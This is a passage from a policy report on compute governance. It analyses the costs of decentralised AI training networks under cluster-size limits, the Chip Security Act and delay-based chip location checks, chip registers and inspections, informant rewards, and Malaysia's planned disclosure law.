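Most of the chips in the two largest networks would also be idle at any moment. Each copy of the model spans two nodes, which must exchange intermediate results over the internet. The published totals imply that each chip does about a fifteenth as much arithmetic as in the smaller networks, presumably because it spends most of its time waiting. The largest network contains about 75,000 H100s, whereas a single data centre could perform 10^26 FLOP in the same 740 days with about 2,000.

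Laws count all the operations a developer performs, including wasteful ones. By that count, the network of 34 nodes would pass 10^25 FLOP after about nine months. The table therefore overstates the cost of crossing a legal threshold, though a developer who stopped there would have a weaker model.

Every network in the table uses data-centre chips. Rahman did not model gaming cards, so the results do not show that a collection of gaming computers could do the same. They are more relevant to resold servers. The 34 nodes need 544 chips, and a Chinese dealer described earlier was taking orders for 200 or 300 restricted chips at a time.

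Developers would have a reason to build these networks and accept the losses in the table only under a strict limit on cluster size, like the treaty's. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 limits cluster size, so a company that wanted to evade either law today could keep its chips together and spend about a third as much to reach 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese company could rent up to the American limit of 758 H100s without splitting them up.

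### How reliable the estimates are

Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The larger networks in the table have models more than ten times that size, and the largest has 2,353 copies. Rahman says the extrapolations are mostly pessimistic, which seems right at 34 copies. The naive extrapolation in Epoch AI's earlier study implies that a network with 34 copies loses about half its computation to divergence, while the simulation deducts 60 per cent. No real run with that many copies supports either figure.

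The Covenant-72B run partly tested the simulation. Its servers compressed their corrections far more than the simulation had originally allowed, so Rahman raised the compression setting from 16-fold to 150-fold. Rahman also counts Covenant's similar quality to Llama 2 70B as confirmation, but this is weak evidence because the models differ in data and age. The run used at most 20 copies, so it did not test divergence at the scale of the larger networks.

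The estimates for the two most expensive networks are the least certain. Splitting a model between nodes requires assumptions about how much the compression reduces quality, and the losses multiply with every split. If the model spanned eight nodes and compression were as harmful as in Rahman's cautious estimate, the quality-adjusted result for 2,000 nodes would be 49 per cent lower. The formula for the size factor also comes from training runs of at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and it could be too high or too low at larger scales.

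The simulation understates the problem of data supply because it assumes that the developer never runs out of new text. By the usual formula, the 34-node run would process about 29 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek-V3, and the largest run would process about 235 trillion, sixteen times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Rahman writes that the largest runs need tens of trillions of unique tokens, which is more than developers have collected from the open web, but the published figures imply far more. The developer would have to repeat the same text many times, with diminishing returns that the simulation leaves out. The result for 10^25 FLOP would probably still hold, but the result for 10^26 FLOP may not.

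A network that runs for two years also gives inspectors and informants two years to find it. Rahman replies that even six-month runs would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins. This is true of the larger networks, but not of the cheap ones that make evasion look easy. In six months the 34 nodes would supply about 2.5 × 10^24 usable FLOP, which is above the treaty's limit but only a quarter of the EU threshold. The two-node network would not reach even the treaty's limit. A developer in a hurry would need several times as many nodes, and each additional copy of the model would reduce efficiency further.

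More nodes also require more people to buy, install and repair the hardware, and any of them might report the project. MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes and could not count on every technician to stay silent. But the largest network in the later simulation has 4,706 nodes, and the one for 10^25 FLOP has 34, which a small and loyal team could probably maintain. The risk of being reported is therefore a strong protection against an attempt to match recent leading models, but it protects much less against a breach of the treaty's own limit.

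### The memory limit

Slower internet connections would make these networks much more expensive. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about $119 million at 30 megabits per second and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. But Rahman rejects a cap on connection speeds. The average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second and uploads at 57, so an effective cap would leave ordinary households with far slower connections than they have now.

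Earlier proposals measured clusters only by computing power, which favours chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so the original treaty would have left a node built from them unregistered. But they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much, so the node can hold a larger model, which reduces the losses from divergence and from training on too much text. Rahman recommends a limit on memory instead.

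The treaty now also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Only 16 of the 50 A100s, or eight GH200s, could stay together without registration. Rahman estimates this would reduce the largest model an unregistered node can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer could train a smaller model or split a large one between nodes, but either would be less efficient.

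MIRI has published two estimates of the effect. In both, the developer would need about five times as many nodes, or roughly 170 instead of 34 for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Rahman, in the paper of May 2026, estimates that such a run would cost roughly 50 per cent more, or about $46 million instead of $31 million. According to MIRI's blog post of April 2026, which summarised the research before publication, the limit nearly doubles the cost of training "frontier-scale models", which would mean about $60 million for the same run. The difference is not explained in either publication. The paper's figure is better to use because it is later and refers to a definite amount of computation. A large company or a state could afford either amount, so the limit would help mainly by creating more sites for inspectors to find.

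The proposal would have no effect in several of the simulated cases, because a node of sixteen H100s has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory and so does not exceed the limit. The cheapest networks for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use such nodes, so the $1.6 million breach of the treaty would cost the same as before. H100 nodes are also the cheapest choice for 10^25 FLOP when connections run at 300 megabits per second or faster. The gap that the proposal closes therefore matters only for 10^25 FLOP runs over slower connections.

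Rahman expects little burden on other people, because research workstations and eight-chip servers with 640 gigabytes stay well below the limit. That is true of H100 servers, but eight Blackwell Ultra chips have 2,304 gigabytes, which is over the limit. The effect on small desktop machines depends on the wording. Rahman and the blog post refer to high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards and desktops do not have, whereas the treaty refers to "accelerator memory". If that includes memory shared between a desktop's main and graphics processors, eleven machines with 128 gigabytes each would form a covered cluster. If only computing power counted, an owner could have more than 60 machines with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip without exceeding the limit.

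The coalition could also lower the limit on computing power, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possibility. A single server with eight H100s would still be legal, but nineteen RTX 5090s in one place would not. The rule would then apply to a small group with twenty gaming cards, though the group would need about nineteen years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

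## The Chip Security Act and checking where a chip is

A limit on the size of clusters does little unless inspectors know where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require evidence that AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in China or another restricted country. The Super Micro indictment gave the bill new urgency in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), and a House committee approved it a week later. Many supporters favour checking a chip's location by timing how quickly it answers a message from a server at a known place.

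### What the bill requires

The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exported, re-exported or transferred it within a foreign country. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached a different user or had been tampered with. The Commerce and Defense departments would also study further safeguards, such as checks on what a chip is computing and ways to alter illegally acquired chips.

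Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered a looser version in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) differs from the original on most of the main points.

| | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What satisfies it | Location verification on the chip | On-site audits, company attestations, timed checks by a server, or another method Commerce accepts |
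| Reports of diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Further safeguards | Study within one year; Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may require them |
| Remote disabling | The study covers ways to alter illegally acquired chips | The bill does not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch" |
| Gaming cards | The fastest are covered | Excluded |

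A passage quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) shows that the committee's March 2026 version still made the reports compulsory. Rehman, a blogger who wants a stricter law, calculates that improved safeguards might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes. The bill would let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but neither version requires it to.

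The original text covered every chip in the main export-control category for AI hardware. That category includes the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, so exporters would have had to add location verification to these gaming cards. The June text excludes chips inside the United States and any chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, but it was close to doing so. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote on 4 December that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had not yet released the final wording. Eastland describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which is closer to the June text than to the original bill.

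### How a delay becomes a distance

Satellite navigation would be the obvious way to locate a chip, but its signals are easy to fake and often do not reach the inside of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains. Delay-based verification uses the chip's network connection instead:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
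2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature and records the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.
4. Software converts this time into the greatest possible distance between the landmark and the chip.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature prevents a different chip from answering. The distance limit is

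*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2

where *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal travels in both directions.

Light covers about 300,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum. In a typical optical fibre it covers about 200,000, according to a draft standard from the IETF (2026), the body that sets technical standards for the internet. Suppose that a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 2 milliseconds:

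vacuum: 300,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 300 km

fibre: 200,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 200 km

The chip could be in Singapore, southern Malaysia or part of Indonesia. It cannot be in China, because even the southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds through fibre.

The assumed signal speed matters for slower replies. If a reply takes 15 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away at fibre speed, which rules out Hainan, or 2,250 kilometres away at the speed of light in a vacuum, which does not. Radio signals travel through air at almost the vacuum speed, so only the larger limit is certain.

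A short delay shows that the chip is inside a circle around the landmark, but doesn't reveal its address. Cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer to the landmark than the circle's edge is. Several landmarks can narrow the area to the overlap of their circles. Even then, moving a chip one kilometre changes the round trip by only about 10 microseconds, which ordinary variations in network traffic can easily hide.

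A long delay proves much less than a short one, because an owner can slow a reply down but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but it cannot prove that a chip is in China unless a landmark there is close to the chip. A chip that fails the check might have moved or might have a poor connection.

Checking a chip's location is harder near a border. Taipei is about 180 kilometres from the coast of mainland China, so a landmark there could rule out the mainland only if the chip replied in less than 1.8 milliseconds at fibre speed, or 1.2 at vacuum speed. The check is easier in Malaysia and Singapore, where much of the alleged diversion took place, because they are far from China.

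### The accuracy of the method in tests

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report that a rudimentary location check already works on H100s, but they do not name its builders or state its accuracy. Alpay and Alpay (2026) give more detailed measurements in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented chips from cloud companies and checked whether the machines were where the companies said.

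Their first attempt went badly. They measured delays between a machine said to be in Sofia and 30 landmarks, and the smallest circle they could place the machine in had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. That ruled out nine of eleven false locations around the world, but not Reykjavik, on the other side of Europe.

A denser network of landmarks gave much better results. For a B200, Alpay and Alpay used 169 measuring devices from RIPE Atlas, a public network that tests internet connections. They discarded one device because its reply was physically impossible for its registered position. The other 168 placed the chip within 44 kilometres of its declared data centre and ruled out all eleven false locations. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 79 kilometres at fibre speed. For an older V100, whose nearest usable landmark was farther away, the result was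 within 270 kilometres.

These measurements support the claim that the method can identify which country a chip is in, at least where landmarks are close. Alpay and Alpay identified each chip by tiny, stable differences in how fast its parts read memory, so they did not test a secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose similar fingerprints because someone with physical access might extract a stored key. They re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small tests.

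### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia built its own location-checking technology in 2025 and demonstrated it privately. The technology estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, and could indicate which country the chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Neither report gives a measured error for the location estimates.

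The company released the software to all data-centre customers in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia (2026) presents it mainly as a maintenance tool. A customer installs a small open-source program on each server, which sends data on temperature, power, faults and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN tried it before the release.

Participation was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that the software would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to take part. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly made participation a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

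On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, Company-1 allegedly bought 80,000 in the Super Micro case. Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or how audits will establish where chips are.

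The announcement weakens the industry's case against tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Google reportedly uses a similar method to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, though it has the advantage of owning both the chips and the data centres.

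*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that an independent body certified by the government, rather than Nvidia, operate the servers used for the checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also rates timed checks as more robust than inventory software. If the final law accepts inventory monitoring on its own, companies could comply with a weaker method than the one CSET recommends.

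### Security and foreign sales

Opponents worry that a tracking function would give attackers a new way to break into the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that American government and military systems use the same chips. An attacker who found a flaw in the tracking function might learn where those chips are or disable them.

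Supporters answer that a timed reply contains no information about the customer's work. This addresses the privacy objection well but the security objection only partly, because any added software can contain mistakes. The June text reduces the danger by not directing Commerce to require remote disabling or hardware changes. It also exempts chips in the United States from the location-checking requirement, although manufacturers might still install the same software on them.

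Foreign customers may distrust a location-checking function. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company denies having. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. Buyers who distrust the function could turn to Chinese chips, which American checks would not cover.

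The bill's supporters expect the opposite effect in some countries. The United States might approve larger sales to Malaysia, for example, if it could confirm that the chips stayed there. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend such relaxations of export controls and could waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. The commercial harm is hard to predict, but Nvidia's decision to impose its own software on foreign neoclouds suggests that the company expects most of them to accept it.

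Trade associations also want proof that the technology works at global scale before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a "Catch-22", because only widespread use could provide the proof. To get around this, CSET suggests letting companies choose their own methods at first and having the government decide after a trial period whether to impose one.

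### False alarms and silent chips

Chips that are where they should be will sometimes fail the check. The blog post *AI Compute Governance* worked through several exercises and found that these false alarms could be frequent. If 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips in Nvidia's system failed a monthly check because of maintenance or slow connections, investigators would have 1,000 false alarms to look into each month.

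Repeating the check would remove many of these alarms, because only the fastest reply matters. Congestion can delay nine out of ten replies without affecting the result, as long as the tenth arrives quickly. Chips in the same server also tend to fail together, so 1,000 alarms might come from about 125 servers. The June text gives owners a reasonable time to repair a fault before anyone has to report it.

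Chips that never respond are a more serious problem. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so it cannot detect diversion from a ship or a warehouse. In the Super Micro case, a two-month deadline for buyers to install their chips would not have triggered an alarm until many of the servers were gone.

It could still have exposed the scheme much sooner than the staged inspections did. A dummy server has no chip to sign a reply, and thousands of servers failing to reply by the summer of 2025 would have given investigators a reason to visit before the August audit.

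A missed location check is therefore useful evidence only if someone has to report it. The 2025 text required reports of "credible information" about diversion, and a missed check might not have qualified. The June text is better because it covers any failure to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted country, but it lets Commerce leave out the reporting requirement altogether. CSET recommends that a single organisation keep track of each chip's intended location, even after resale. Otherwise, a chip could pass from one dealer to another until no one was responsible for tracking it.

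Nothing in the bill would stop a chip from working if it does not report its location. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. That would restrict the chip itself, but it would also revive the fear that the United States could switch off chips in other countries' data centres.

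### Investigations and chips already abroad

Timing checks are cheap compared with the hardware they protect. Avellar and Grunewald put the software at less than $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Company-1 paid about $12.5 million for just 50 servers. Investigating alarms would cost more. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as severely short of resources. Location checks could help BIS choose which sites to visit, but people would still be needed to make the visits.

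The bill also comes late for much of the existing stock. If it became law in December 2026, its main requirement could take effect as late as December 2027. The requirement applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred after it takes effect, so it would cover an older chip abroad only when the owner lawfully sold or moved it. Chips already smuggled into China would stay outside the system, because their owners have no reason to install the software.

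Older hardware may not support the full check. TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence runs on the H100's generation but offers cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only on Blackwell and newer models. Nvidia said in 2025 that it was exploring support for the A100's generation, but TecnoAndroid does not list that generation as supported. For chips without such proof, an auditor would have to rely more on inspections.

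Knowing a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This limitation is mainly a reason to combine location checks with customer checks like those in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### Single cards and small clusters

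The method works poorly for gaming cards. Most have no approved location that a landmark could confirm, and an owner may switch a card off for weeks, take it to a new home or sell it to a stranger. Alpay and Alpay note that Nvidia's hardware-based proof of identity is not available on consumer cards. They measured a stable fingerprint on an RTX 5090 during a six-hour test, but checking a card this way requires the operator to run a program and someone to have recorded the fingerprint beforehand.

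The number of owners would also overwhelm investigators. At the same 1 per cent failure rate, ten million cards would produce 100,000 alarms a month, mostly from separate households. Requiring location checks on gaming cards would also mean recording the locations of millions of people who are not suspected of anything.

Owners of gaming cards also have the time and motive to remove restrictions they dislike. Nvidia began limiting cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards in February 2021, and independent programmers completely removed the limit about fifteen months later.

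Even a perfect location check would reveal little about a small group running an open-weight model, because it would only confirm that the group's cards are in the country where the group bought them.

The method would also need changes to enforce a limit on cluster size, such as the treaty's 16 H100s. A circle with a radius of 79 kilometres covers nearly 20,000 square kilometres, so it cannot show whether two groups of chips are in the same building or in different towns. A landmark inside each registered data centre could confirm that the declared chips were nearby, but it would not find undeclared clusters.

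## Registers, informants and inspections for chips already sold

A location check is useful only if someone has recorded where the chip should be. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Fist and Grunewald found that BIS had no reliable way of knowing this. They proposed an official register of who holds each exported AI chip, which owners would have to keep up to date. Inspectors could then check the entries. Neither the register nor the inspections would reveal undeclared chips. To find those, a government depends largely on informants.

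### From first sale to scrap

Exporters would supply the register's first entries. Under the CNAS proposal, they would need a licence, which BIS would normally grant on condition that they reported where the chips went. The United States already requires similar reports for some high-performance computers. BIS could also require exporters to include a term in contracts for large orders obliging the buyer to get any necessary licence before reselling.

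Later owners would report each resale, loss or destruction. Requiring both buyer and seller to report a resale would help, because investigators could immediately follow up on any chip that left one owner's entry without appearing in another's. Repairs are harder to track because workshops can move a chip to a new circuit board, so the register would have to identify the chip itself.

Fist and Grunewald estimate that about 5 per cent of export-controlled chips fail each year. At that rate, owners would write off 50,000 chips a year from a stock of one million, five times the number that the proposal treats as large-scale smuggling. BIS would therefore need proof that written-off chips had been destroyed, or the register would lose track of working chips as well as failed ones.

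### Chips already in use

A register that starts with new exports omits chips already sold. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would cover those chips too. Member countries' police and intelligence agencies would search for them using supply-chain records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, public information, informants and short-notice inspections. Any group of chips above the treaty's limit would have to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would need continuing physical access until built-in mechanisms could reliably report how the chips were being used.

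An agency could start with manufacturers' sales records. Few companies make AI chips, so it could add up their sales and subtract what owners declare to estimate how many chips are undeclared. A similar comparison exposed the gap in Megaspeed's inventory. The method works less well for chips that have been resold several times, because the first buyer may have closed down or kept no record of who bought them next.

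### The second-hand market

Owners inside the United States do not have to report sales of used AI chips, so there is no official count of the trade. The potential supply is large. Fist and Grunewald cite a report that Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s in 2023, mostly to American companies. Those chips are now three years old, and their owners can buy much faster ones. The 544 chips in Rahman's 34-site network equal about a thousandth of that projected total.

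Prices are uncertain too. In a cost model, Rahman assumes $7,000 for an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and $25,000 for an H100, but these figures are not from completed second-hand sales. At those prices, 50 A100s would cost $350,000 and 16 H100s would cost $400,000, so the older chips, whose extra memory makes them attractive for scattered training, would also cost less.

Registering only new chips would therefore leave a gap for years. At a failure rate of 5 per cent a year, more than three quarters of today's stock would still work in five years. Rahman adds that newer training software can combine different kinds of chip in one run. A developer could declare its new hardware and secretly add older, unregistered chips.

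### How many inspections it takes

Under the CNAS proposal, BIS would pick chips at random every two weeks and tell their owners to mail them to one of 30 American trade offices around the world. The deadline would be short enough that a chip in China or Russia would be very unlikely to arrive in time. Staff would check the chip's identity, look for tampering, use the package to confirm where it was sent from, and return it within a day or two. If a chip did not arrive, BIS could investigate its owner and any previous owners.

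Suppose that a share *p* of chips or sites is in breach of the rules. One random inspection misses the breach with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* inspections all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 10,000 of one million registered chips are missing, the missing share *p* is 0.01, and 229 inspections give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Doing this every six months means checking about one chip in 2,000 each year. CNAS puts the cost at about $11 million a year, nearly all of it for staff and other fixed expenses.

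Actual smuggling has been much larger. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 3 per cent of the world's installed base to China. If the same share of chips on a register were missing, 76 inspections would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, and the register would name its owner. Small diversions are harder to detect. For the same chance of noticing the loss of 544 chips, BIS would need about 4,200 inspections if the register held one million chips, and more than 42,000 if it held ten million. Fist and Grunewald planned for 30,000 a year.

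The same formula applies to inspections of buildings. Rahman cites the visits that the United States and Russia made to each other's nuclear sites, at up to 18 a year, as a precedent for inspections at short notice. The table shows what 18 visits would achieve in a country with 55 large data centres, the number Malaysia had operating in November 2026, and among 10,000 small premises that could each hold 16 H100s. The numbers of small sites in breach come from Rahman's simulated networks.

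| Places to inspect | In breach | Chance that 18 visits find one | Visits for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 large data centres | 3 | 64% | 42 |
| 10,000 small premises | 170 | 27% | 135 |
| 10,000 small premises | 34 | 6% | 677 |
| 10,000 small premises | 7 | 1% | 3,289 |

The formula allows for repeat visits. If inspectors never went back to the same large data centre, 29 visits would give them the 90 per cent chance, and they could visit all 55. The figure of 10,000 small premises is generous to the inspectors, because a great many buildings can supply the 20 kilowatts or so that two servers with eight H100s each need. A network would need 170 sites to reach the EU threshold with the treaty's memory limit and 34 without it, so the limit would cut the inspectors' work to a fifth.

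BIS made about 1,000 checks on buyers in 2021, covering every kind of controlled product. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* describes BIS as having fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million. Searching small premises at random would use up most of that capacity for a modest chance of success, so inspectors need a lead first. A single visit can then produce evidence against the whole network, although Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time because some training methods keep working after losing a few sites.

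All these figures assume that inspectors recognise every breach they see, but the staged inspection in the Super Micro case suggests that they sometimes won't. If they recognised only half, they would need about twice as many visits. Inspectors may also miss breaches if owners know when to expect them. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act, as a House committee passed it in March 2026, allows "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to move hardware before the auditors arrive.

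### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Informants can give inspectors leads that random visits lack. The U.S. Congress' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people who report export control violations. If their information leads to a fine, they may receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects. Lawfare reports that several smuggling cases in 2024 involved shipments worth more than $100 million each. A $100 million fine, paid in full, would bring an informant $10 million to $30 million.

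The bill gives the Commerce Department 120 days to set up the programme and a secure website for reports. Commerce would have 60 days from receiving a report to decide whether it was credible and, if so, to open an investigation. It would have to update the informant at least every 90 days, though *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, says every 30 days.

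Informants could report anonymously, but Commerce could require their names before paying them. An employer that dismissed or punished someone for reporting would have to give the job back, pay double the lost wages with interest, and cover legal costs. Foreign citizens could claim rewards, which is important because the people who repack servers or arrange their resale often work outside the United States. But the protection against dismissal is enforceable in American courts, so it would do little for a technician at a Chinese company.

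Government employees doing their jobs and people on US sanctions lists can't claim. Compliance staff and auditors normally can't claim for what they learn at work, unless they have reason to believe the company is obstructing an investigation, or 120 days have passed since they reported the matter internally. This rule is presumably meant to keep them from selling information they are already paid to act on. But they are often the first to notice a suspicious order, and servers can leave the country in much less than 120 days.

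The reward also depends on someone paying a fine. The bill's programme covers information that leads to fines or the forfeiture of property, but its clause on awards mentions only fines. An informant who helped the government seize a shipment from a bankrupt dealer might therefore get nothing.

The model for rewarding informants is the whistleblower programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. IAPS's *Issue Brief* credits it with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. That record is encouraging, but investors and rival firms can also notice fraud at a listed company. Buyers of smuggled chips want the trade to continue, so an insider may be the only witness with a reason to report it.

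A House committee approved its version of the bill by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its version on 20 May without opposition. The tracking site wtfvote.us lists the Senate version as held at the desk, meaning the House has received it but not sent it to a committee. Other chip legislation has moved further. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) lists three chip measures in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, but this bill is not among them. If the bill does not become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

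### More sites, more witnesses

Rahman points out that each extra site in a secret training network adds people who might report it, whereas a small team in one secure building could run a central cluster.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a project independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. With ten people in one building, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18 per cent. With two people at each of 34 sites, it rises to 75 per cent. With two at each of the 4,706 sites in Rahman's largest network, at least one report is practically certain.

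The weak point in this calculation is the number of people per site. If ten technicians looked after all 34 sites, the chance would fall back to 18 per cent. People's decisions are also not independent. One arrest could persuade many to talk, and a threat from the police could keep everyone quiet. Rewards need no new hardware, though, and work for chips of any age. The pending bill covers only export violations, so Rahman recommends a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs.

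### Rahman's ratings

Rahman also rates six measures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden they would place on everyone else. The ratings are Rahman's own judgement, not results of the simulation.

| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on connection speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
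| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for informants | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Traffic monitoring is rated so low because most internet traffic is encrypted and the scattered sites need less than 40 megabits per second, which an ordinary household connection can provide. The high rating for a register depends on location verification, which much of the existing hardware can't fully support, so "medium" would fit the evidence better for chips already sold. The high rating for informants is more justified for a network of hundreds of sites than for one of two or seven.

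Rahman also expects financial investigators to help, since a private company that spent $441 million on undeclared hardware would attract attention. The seven-site network costs $6.3 million, which is much easier to overlook. Even very large purchases can pass scrutiny if the buyer gives a false account of them, as Company-1 allegedly did.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is preparing a simpler kind of register. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processors they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, and the duty to disclose would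 cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American ones out of the country (The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). If officials also had import figures, they could subtract permitted exports from imports to work out how many chips should still be in the country, but they would then have to check that the chips were there.

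Electricity use is a rough check on whether chips are still in a data centre. A data centre with 8,000 H100s in eight-chip servers should draw up to about 10 megawatts. If its tenant had shipped all of them abroad, the missing load would be obvious, even if dummy servers had taken their place. If the tenant had shipped 800, the load would fall by about one megawatt, which a quiet week could also explain. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that chips do not always run at their rated power and that cooling and other equipment vary between sites. It concludes that only physical audits or the tracking of individual chips would establish how many chips are present. Johari did not say whether the law would require serial numbers or inspections.

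Data centres will also have to pay for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use. This is mainly meant to stop them from reserving too much, but it would also raise the cost of keeping an empty hall as a cover for re-exports.

### The burden on owners

The CNAS inspections would disrupt a large data centre only slightly. For every 2,000 chips, it would lose the use of about one for a few days each year, and it already has to replace around 100 a year because of ordinary breakdowns. Smaller owners have fewer spares, so BIS would keep replacements to lend them. Fist and Grunewald also suggest exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as such sales remain a small part of the market.

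That exemption would spare most universities and small companies, but it would not suit the treaty well. Two exempt purchases add up to 16 H100s, the number at each site in Rahman's cheapest network. A government that wanted to find such networks would have to register single servers, which would affect many more owners. Extending the register to gaming cards would cover millions of households.

A register would also be sensitive because it would list valuable hardware by address and, if leaked, show competitors or foreign intelligence services how much computing power each company had. In Malaysia, most data centres have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and those that only rent out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, wants a secure and confidential way to report before anything else. Limiting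 the entries to the chip, its legal owner and its location would reduce the harm from a leak but would leave out the user, whom the US rule on remote access is meant to identify.

### When the state is cheating

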